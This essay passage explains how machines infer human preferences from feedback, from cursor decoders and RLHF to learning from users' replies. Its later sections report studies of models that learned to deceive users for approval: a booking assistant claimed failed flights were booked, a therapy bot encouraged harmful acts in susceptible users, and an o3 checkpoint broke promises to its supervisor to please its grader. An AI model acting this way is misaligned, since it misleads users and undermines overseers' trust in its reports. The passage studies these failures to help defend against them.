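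In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it and chose the best rule given that response. People adjusted in turn, and the outcome became better for them and worse for the machine.

In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different rules of the form *m* = *L* × *h*, measured which gave it the lower cost, and changed *L* in that direction. After repeated rounds, people's actions had moved towards the outcome that minimised the machine's cost, and their own costs had risen. The machine's final cost was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible. The machine needed only people's actions and its own cost, not an estimate of what people wanted.

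People still responded sensibly, as in the last row of the table, where 0 is the best choice the rule allows. A person who has learned to control a device smoothly may therefore have adapted to a rule that serves some other goal. The experiment used a simple game in which each action was a single number, and participants couldn't see the machine's action. If they had seen it, they might have recognised the rule and resisted it.

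A designer could also use such steering for the person's benefit. In Gillam's report, Burden suggests that a rehabilitation device could elicit movements or muscle activity that are hard to produce on instruction. For example, if a patient keeps using their stronger muscles because that moves the cursor with less effort, the device could gradually change its decoder to make the weaker muscles more useful. But the device's cost function has to describe the right kind of recovery, because the patient will also adapt to a badly chosen cost function.

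## What must be assumed before human feedback reveals a preference

People who train language models can ask questions in words, which a prosthetic arm can't do. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to fit a model to human preferences, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to produce answers that score highly. The reward is latent, as in IGL, and the annotator's click is the feedback signal. But the designers have already specified what a click means, so the program does not learn it.

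### The formula behind RLHF

The usual specification is the Bradley-Terry model, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write as

P(A chosen over B) = e^*u*(A) / (e^*u*(A) + e^*u*(B))

where *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Dividing the top and bottom by e^*u*(A) gives 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))), so only the difference in reward matters. With no difference, annotators choose A half the time. They choose it 73 per cent of the time if A is better by 1, and 95 per cent if it is better by 3. The program works backwards and looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

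The model allows for mistakes, as long as people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is larger. It also assumes from the start that a click is meant to mark the better answer. Suppose the annotators had misread their instructions and always tried to click on the worse answer. Changing the sign of every reward swaps the probabilities of choosing A and B, so the rewards *u* with "chosen means better" predict exactly the same clicks as the rewards −*u* with "chosen means worse". As with the lamp, no number of clicks can separate these two readings.

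That assumption is safe for a button labelled "better". It is less safe to assume that a single reward function describes everybody's choices, or that people's mistakes are random.

### Annotators who differ in hidden ways

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Its developers ask users which content they prefer, such as whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so training on their answers removes the Pell Grant information that poorer students need.

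Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer the other content, which is worth 1 unit more to them, while 20 per cent prefer the Pell Grant information, which is worth 10 units more to them. On average, the grant information is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But the program has only the clicks, 80 per cent of which go to the other content, so its formula rates that content as better by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

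Income here is *hidden context*, anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the program's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there is hidden context and annotators compare every pair equally often, the formula ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average proportion of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. Borda count is a voting rule with well-known weaknesses. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. Answer B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70 per cent, so B ranks first even though most annotators prefer A.

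The three who prefer A can make it win by falsely reporting that C is better than B, which lowers B's average to 40 per cent. Annotators who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, and if they do, their choices no longer show which option they think is better.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged how helpful answers were and others had judged how harmless they were. A wide range revealed where the two standards conflicted. Scoring such answers cautiously made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into producing what it should refuse. The method detects disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose preference should count.

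### Mistakes that point the same way

Systematic mistakes don't average out the way random ones do. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person on a grid who plans only a few steps ahead. The person goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A program that assumes roughly rational choices concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, unless it accounts for the person's limited planning. In the study's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed the inference of rewards far more than the irrationality itself did.

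It is less clear how accurate the model has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the error in the reward shrank steadily as the model improved, which is encouraging if we can measure how people actually choose. But the study did not address cases where several rewards fit the same behaviour equally well, and a better model of behaviour doesn't resolve that ambiguity.

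### Goals and ways of pursuing them

A learner who sees a person switch on a lamp can reasonably infer that the person wanted light. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what makes this inference reasonable. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, the policy *p*(*R*).

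Suppose someone switches the lamp on every evening. At least three pairs of goal and planner explain this:

| What the person wants | How the person acts on it |
|---|---|
| Light | Does whatever serves the goal best |
| Darkness | Does whatever serves the goal worst |
| Nothing in particular | Switches the lamp on every evening, whatever the goal |

The second row looks absurd, but it fits the evidence perfectly. For any planner *p*, Armstrong and Mindermann define an opposite planner −*p*, which does with each goal what *p* would do with the reverse of that goal:

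(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

Giving the opposite planner the opposite goal cancels both changes:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

An agent that perfectly pursues a goal therefore acts the same in every situation as one that perfectly avoids the goal's opposite. The arithmetic is the same as in the lamp example, with the planner as the code because it maps what a person wants to what an observer sees.

The third row generalises too. Any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. They also show that, whatever the machine does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

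When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The planner that ignores its goal is among the simplest, because the program only has to describe the behaviour.

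A realistic description is probably much longer, because it has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of what those people wanted would have to separate such effects from their real liking for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann use arguments of this kind to support their claim that realistic descriptions are longer, but the claim is a conjecture. They do prove their result about reversed pairs, assuming only a programming language that can express a minus sign briefly.

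People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, for instance about which wishes are normal and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that a machine needs some of them too.

The robot in the T-shaped corridor described earlier could work out both the user's goal and the code without labels because its list of goals was short, so the example does not contradict the result. The two goals on the list, the left and right ends of the crossbar, were not exact opposites, because both required the robot to move up the stem. If the list had also included "stay as far as possible from the left end", a user with that goal and a reversed code would have sent the same signals as a user who wanted the left end. Leaving strange goals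 off the list is a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept in a corridor.

### Treating the person as a teacher

One response is to assume that the person takes the observer into account when acting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, known as CIRL, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity *θ* that only the person knows. The robot should help satisfy the person's wishes rather than adopt them as its own, so if it observes that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch them coffee.

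The person shares in the robot's success and so has a reason to teach it. In the paper's example, the person values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*, with *θ* between 0 and 1. First the person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

A person with *θ* = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If they acted as if working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If they instead make one of each, that is worth only 1.00, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 in the demonstration, but what the robot makes is worth 4.1 more.

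The same action therefore means different things depending on what the robot expects. If the robot assumes the person is ignoring it, one of each means that *θ* is exactly 0.5, but if it assumes the person is teaching, *θ* could be anywhere between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations that simply did the task well. The robot also learned less when it expected perfect behaviour, because many different goals then lead to the same best path.

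CIRL gives the person and the robot a motive to understand each other, but it doesn't give them a shared code. The best pair of strategies depends on the two being able to coordinate perfectly before the person learns *θ*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is infeasible in reality, and leave the question of how two independent parties reach such an agreement to later work.

In the office-supplies game, as in Lewis's signalling games, a shared goal doesn't determine which code the two sides will use. Suppose they have settled on a reversed code, in which making staples means "I want paperclips". A person who wants only paperclips makes two worthless staples and gets 90 paperclips. The natural code would yield 92, but if the person alone switched to it, the result would be two paperclips and 90 staples. Neither side can do better by switching alone.

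Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to compute solutions, which also works when the person isn't fully rational. The robot still needs a roughly correct model of how the person acts.

### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a general recipe for such a model. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and require the designer to specify two things. The *choice set* contains everything the person could have done. The *grounding function* *ψ* says which robot behaviour each option stands for. The person then picks option *c* with probability

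P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × *r*(*ψ*(*c*)))

where *r* is the reward and *β* expresses how reliably the person picks the best option. With two robot behaviours as the options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The recipe also covers signals that people don't think of as answers. A person who presses a robot's off switch has chosen "stop here" over "carry on", so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than standing still. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey literally by not moving at all, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The robot can infer this because the recipe includes the instructions the person didn't give. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people judge a robot relative to their expectations, and therefore interpret punishment as "worse than what I expected you to do". People with low expectations might then reward mediocre behaviour.

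The designer specifies the code by writing the grounding function. The assumption that *β* is positive sets the direction. Reversing the signs of both *β* and *r* leaves every probability unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as between the pursuer and the avoider.

A robot can also infer the wrong preference if it is mistaken about the choice set, the options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that they like paying more for fewer peanuts. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the shopper prefers the flashy pack by 2 units or the cheaper one by 2 units, with *β* at 1. Each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the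 first hypothesis by e², about 7.4, so five purchases multiply them by about 22,000. Yet the purchases gave no information about which pack the shopper prefers, because the shopper never saw the cheaper one.

In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the median loss was zero for every type of choice-set error they tested, so these errors often did no harm. But the average loss was far higher for the worst type than for the others, and in extreme cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

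### Reactions in conversation

People who talk to a language model also react to its answers without being asked. They say thanks, complain, or rephrase the request. This resembles the setting for IGL, except that a language model has already learned from other text what "thanks" and "that's wrong" usually mean.

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested whether this is enough to learn from. A person and a model both saw the same ten abstract shapes, in different orders. The person knew which three to five were the targets and described them over up to 20 turns, while the model selected and deselected shapes. After each round of games, the original version of the model reread the conversations and judged from the person's next message whether they were satisfied with each action. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the actions judged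 satisfactory.

Over six rounds, the share of successful games rose from 31 to 82 per cent. Pairs of people always succeeded. To check whether the players had simply become better at describing shapes, the researchers brought back the untrained model in the last round. It succeeded in 33 per cent of games, which suggests that training caused the improvement. People who checked the reactions the model had judged positive found more than 90 per cent of them positive or neutral. The model could judge reactions well even while it was bad at the game, because disappointment sounds much the same whatever the task.

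The researchers supplied part of the code themselves. Their prompt listed words that often signal a correction, such as "no" and "undo", and words that signal approval, such as "good" and "yes". They also told the model to count moving on to the next stage as approval and to lean towards "negative" when in doubt. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses keywords instead of a model for this step, scoring the user's next message −1 for "redo", for example, and up to +1 for "thanks". The rule weakens the score when the next message has little to do with the previous one, but a sarcastic "thanks" on the same subject would still count as praise.

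Feedback is harder to recognise in ordinary conversation than in a game. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In the later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback, mostly complaints. In about a hundred hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

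A stronger model would presumably interpret the messages better, but it would still have to decide what the praise was for. In LMSYS, Liu and colleagues found many users who praised a model for going along with a jailbreak, to encourage it to continue. Their "Great job" is sincere, but a model that learned from it would get better at producing harmful answers.

Complaints were also an unreliable guide. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini revise answers in response to WildChat users' complaints, then trained a smaller model on the revisions. The smaller model's score on short questions rose from 6.09 to 6.86 out of 10, but its score on longer, more detailed requests fell from 26.0 to 23.4. Training on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts, with no complaints involved, raised both scores, to 6.19 and 28.7. The researchers suggest that the score on detailed requests may have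 fallen because a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows explicit instructions less closely.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use users' replies to train a model without sorting them into praise and complaints. They calculate how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen the user's next message first, and compare that with the word's original probability. Suppose a user asks for "YES or NO", gets a whole sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.5 to 0.1, the word gets a score of ln(0.1/0.5), about −1.6, and training makes it less likely. Unrelated messages barely change the probabilities, so the model learns little from them.

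Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. Its win rate on a standard test of answer quality rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its scores on four other measures improved. With randomly selected conversations, the win rate reached 50.7 per cent, but performance on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly. In another test, a language model played a user with particular tastes, such as a preference for short, casual answers. When the researchers reversed those tastes after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon reversed its style too. This flexibility also makes the method easy to misuse, and the researchers warn that it can't distinguish a well-meaning user from one who is steering the model towards harmful behaviour.

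They also show when their method amounts to maximising the user's latent reward. It does so if users choose their next message by a formula like the one Jeon and colleagues use, and if the model revises its answers exactly as Bayes' rule would require. They call both assumptions idealised. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which also learns from users' follow-up messages, states a weaker premise:

average of (reward after the feedback − reward before it) > 0

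Inferring a preference from feedback requires assuming that, on average, people like the answer that follows their feedback better than the one before it. This assumption can fail in a particular conversation if the model misinterprets the message, or if the person has moved on to another part of the task or changed their goal.

Most people who are satisfied give no feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models this for signals such as copying an answer. It assumes that a person copies an answer only if they like it and bother to copy it. Suppose people like 60 of 100 answers and copy one in ten of those. They copy 6 answers, and they like 54 of the 94 they don't copy. A program that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would be wrong about more than half of them.

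### What fixes the meaning of a signal

Each method in this and the earlier sections rules out wrong readings with something that the signals themselves don't contain:

| Approach | What fixes the meaning | When the reading can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Labels: an instruction says what the person meant | The person doesn't follow the instruction, or the code drifts |
| Decoders trained on many people | Resemblance between a new user and earlier ones | The new user's signals are unusual |
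| Consistency test | A list of goals, one of which the person keeps to | The person switches goals, or the record can't separate two goals |
| Interaction-grounded learning | Rarity of success: a reference policy usually fails | Most actions are acceptable |
| RLHF | A model of human choice: the better answer wins more often | Annotators differ in hidden ways or share a bias |
| Reward-rational choice | A model of human choice, with a list of options and what each stands for | The person never considered some of the options |
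| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A shared understanding of how the person would teach each goal | The two sides expect different ways of teaching |
| Follow-up messages | The ordinary meaning of words | People praise harmful answers, stay silent or change the subject |

### How far the analogy reaches

Decoding a cursor command is comparable to learning what people value because in both cases a machine has to infer an objective it can't observe from signals whose relation to that objective is also uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs and the lamp's reversed codes are algebraically the same, so the negative results carry over.

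The successes of interface research carry over less easily, partly because interface tasks have few goals. The live consistency tests had 25 possible target squares, and a speller has a few dozen keys. A list that short can leave out the troublesome opposites. An assistant's reward function has to rank every possible answer to every request, and nobody can write a list of such functions that is sure to include the right one.

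Success in an interface task is also usually binary. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* lists conversations with language models as an application, but its latent reward is still either 0 or 1. A binary reward suits advice less well than a restaurant booking, because advice can be accurate but hurtful, or welcome now and regretted later. When there are several standards for success, assuming that success is rare is no longer enough to work out what each reaction means.

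The most important difference is that the user of an interface knows the target. In most of the experiments, a researcher had just told them what it was. CIRL likewise assumes that a person knows their values, *θ*, from the start and that *θ* never changes. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. If a person has no settled view, there may be no fixed quantity for the signals to reveal, and asking about their values may help create the answer.

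This also removes the means of checking the result. Researchers could tell whether a self-calibrating cursor had found the right square because they had picked the square. For values, they can usually compare the result only with more human judgements, which may share the same bias.

Unlike muscle signals, "yes" and "no" mean the same thing to nearly everyone, so a complete reversal of the code is unlikely when people express their values in language. Local reversals are more plausible. Approval might track what is good on most subjects but its opposite on a few, as with the users who praised successful jailbreaks. These may be harder to notice, because a system that misreads one kind of feedback in fifty looks well calibrated on average. Developers can look for local reversals where they have an independent standard, for example by checking whether annotators prefer correct proofs to persuasive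 wrong ones, but they have no such standard for deciding whether a blunt answer is kinder than a gentle one.

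## When the learner can influence the feedback it learns from

A customer asks a booking assistant for a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. If the assistant reports the error, the customer is annoyed. If it reports that the flight is booked, the customer says thanks, and a program that learns from customers' reactions records a success. The program has correctly interpreted the customer's reaction as pleasure, even though the customer has no flight.

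### A flattering policy

Suppose a reward decoder outputs "success" after 90 per cent of real successes and 10 per cent of failures. An honest policy that gives people what they want 60 per cent of the time scores

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A flattering policy succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If people reacted to its failures in the usual way, it would score 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. But it praises people and hides its mistakes, so the decoder detects approval in 80 per cent of rounds and the policy scores 0.80. An honest policy would have to succeed 87.5 per cent of the time to match that. A learner that keeps the higher-scoring policy will therefore choose the flattering one over an honest one that succeeds twice as often.

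This breaks the original IGL assumption of conditional independence, because people's reaction to a failure now depends on what the machine did. If the decoder still recognises 90 per cent of the flattering policy's successes, they contribute 0.27 to its score. The other 0.53 must come from failures, so about 76 per cent of its failures draw approval, compared with 10 per cent of the honest policy's.

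Calibration wouldn't reveal the problem if every failure in the calibration data was honest. Action-inclusive IGL, which learns a separate decoder for each action, could in principle learn that thanks mean little after flattery. But it would have to tell success from failure using reactions that hardly differ, since people approve after 90 per cent of successes and 76 per cent of failures. It also assumes that everyone reacts to a given action in the same way, which is false if flattery works on only some people.

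### Training on simulated users

The booking assistant comes from an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, and their reactions stood in for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

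Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings tested. The booking assistant learned to report failed bookings as successful, or to talk users out of travelling. In a therapy setting, the model encouraged users who wanted support for drug use or violence. The model left out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and agreed with even extreme views when they asked about politics.

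The researchers then made only some of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Extending the flattery example shows why a developer could miss this. Suppose the honest policy scores 0.58 with everyone, while flattery scores 0.80 with the susceptible 2 per cent and 0.30 with the rest. Flattering everyone would average only 0.31. Flattering only the susceptible users averages 0.98 × 0.58 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.584, barely above the honest policy's 0.58. But flattery gains 0.22 in each conversation with a susceptible user, and the policy can learn from that difference during training.

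Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed their reactions so that harmful replies could win approval. The experiment therefore shows how such feedback affects a model during training, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to teach a model harmful replies. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about which annotator will rate its answer.

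### The GPT-4o update

Ratings from real users contributed to a failure in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and newer training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures for how much the ratings or any other change contributed.

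The model had passed its checks before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Such trials measure success by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If a model has learned to win approval, a trial that measures approval will make it look better.

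The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This raises the question of how strongly people prefer agreement.

### A weak preference can have a large effect

People's preference for answers that agree with them seems to be weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. Paid crowdworkers chose the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points among visitors to a public website that compares models, and 1.5 points among annotators in five countries recruited for research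 on diverse values.

Much of this preference was reasonable, because many of the users' claims were correct. The groups differed most when the user's claim was invalid. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the website's visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer's choice of annotators therefore affects how much flattery the reward encourages.

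Training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard objective, which rewards high-scoring answers but penalises departures from the original model. The ideal solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(*k* × reward)

where *k* measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Suppose annotators choose an answer that agrees with a false claim over one that corrects it 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(55/45), about 0.2. If the original model agrees with false claims 20 per cent of the time and all agreeing answers have this same advantage, the new model agrees 23 per cent of the time with *k* at 1, 65 per cent with *k* at 10 and 93 per cent with *k* at 20.

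### Following the grader

In these examples, training favours flattery whether or not the model represents the process that scores it. A more capable model may work out what its grader (the program or person scoring its answers) rewards, and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what the developers intend.

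To test whether a model follows the grader or the user, the researchers trained two copies of it on invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should use more single quotation marks than the second. Putting the preferences in the training documents instead of the prompt made the model less likely to recognise that it was being tested.

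They applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, before any safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader produced little change, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

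A second experiment pitted honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early in training | Late in training |
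|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. Good behaviour in a test may depend on what the model expects the test to reward.

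The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain in two of the four main sets of tasks. But the method did pass a check on a model that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had separately trained to cheat on programming tests. That model's average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

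### When the machine changes what the person wants

The booking customer's goal stays the same, so we can say that the assistant failed. Failure is harder to judge when the interaction changes the goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

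Bob values each conspiracy-theory recommendation at −100 before he changes and at +100 afterwards. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. If a system counts Bob's reaction at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories in all five rounds scores −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so changing him is the best policy by this measure. Bob's reactions are all sincere, and a perfect decoder would give the same total.

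With the lamp, the machine lacked a fact about the person, and a calibration trial could have supplied it. Here, the machine could know both of Bob's reward functions exactly and still not know which one to serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, including these five:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The machine gains by making the person easier to please |
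| Their preferences at the start | A later change of mind doesn't count, even a good one |
| Their preferences at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The preferences they would have had without the machine | The machine can't help them develop better ones |
| All the preferences they could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

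Using the initial preferences is less safe than it looks. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one. This approach can also make people unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

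The fifth rule lets the machine act only if every version of the person would judge the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. This permits some helpful influence, but in Bob's case the machine can only leave him alone. Each of the eight rules either allows influence that people might object to or can be too cautious to be useful.

The numbers alone don't show whether an influence is objectionable. The arithmetic could be the same if the example involved music lessons that a reluctant child comes to love instead of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to judge which changes are legitimate. People often make such judgements acceptably when they teach or advise one another, without a general theory of when it is right to change someone's mind.

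### Several kinds of feedback

One remedy is to require approval from a second source that the machine can't influence, and to count a round only if both sources approve. Suppose the second source also approves 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, and its errors are independent of the first decoder's. The honest policy then scores 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. The flattering policy scores about 0.30, because the second source rejects most of the failures that the first one approved. If flattery affects both sources in the same way and they always agree, the scores stay at 0.58 for the honest policy and 0.80 for the flattering one.

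The sources of feedback therefore have to depend on different things, and using different sensors is not enough to ensure this. A customer who wrongly believes a flight is booked may press thumbs-up, smile and write "thanks". All three signals depend on that belief, but the airline's records do not.

Williams and colleagues tried a second source of feedback by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harmful behaviour. In the booking task, though, the model stopped falsely reporting success and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

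Automated judges can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as empathy and social harmony, then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Because the values were chosen for their likely effect, the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

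### Judgements made later

Another remedy is to collect feedback only after people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping assistants on ratings given straight after the conversation, and others on ratings given after a simulation of the purchase and its outcome. Language models played the customers during training, but the researchers then tested the assistants with 200 people.

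Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about products whose features they couldn't see. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
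| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received similar immediate ratings, but their later ratings differed. The first assistant had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. With the second method, the simulated outcome didn't depend on what the assistant had told the customer, so a false claim couldn't improve it.

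A later judgement works well here because the customer's requirement stays fixed and someone can check whether the product meets it. It doesn't help in Bob's case, because he approves of the recommendations once they have changed him. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging everything by a person's final preferences puts no limit on how a machine may influence those preferences. The person might also not learn of the failure for years, or ever.

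Changing how far ahead the system plans has mixed effects. A system that considers only the next recommendation has no incentive to convert Bob, because the first step loses 100 and the benefits come later. It does have an incentive to show clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid the clickbait but convert Bob.

### Limits on optimisation

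Developers can also optimize less strongly for the learned reward. In the earlier calculation, reducing *k* from 20 to 1 cut agreement with false claims from 93 to 23 per cent. The same formula governs the useful effects of training, so a lower *k* would reduce those too. Gentler training makes a biased reward less harmful but does not correct the bias.

The effect of *k* can even change direction. Shapira and colleagues show that a reward can score corrections higher on average but give a few agreeing answers extremely high scores. Mild training then reduces agreement, while strong training increases it because those few answers come to dominate. A developer who tests the model after mild training could therefore wrongly expect more training to reduce agreement further.

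A more targeted proposal is to penalise agreement just enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. This preserves as much as possible of what the model would otherwise have learned. But it requires a way to recognise unwarranted agreement, and it covers only the behaviour the designer has named. For example, a penalty for agreeing with a user's false beliefs wouldn't stop a booking assistant from giving the user a new false belief.

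### Would brain signals be harder to influence?

Error potentials are involuntary, so politeness might affect them less than it affects a thumbs-up. Someone who clicks "helpful" to be kind could still produce an error potential in response to the machine's mistake. This is a reason to test error potentials as a second source of feedback, but not evidence that they would resist a machine's influence.

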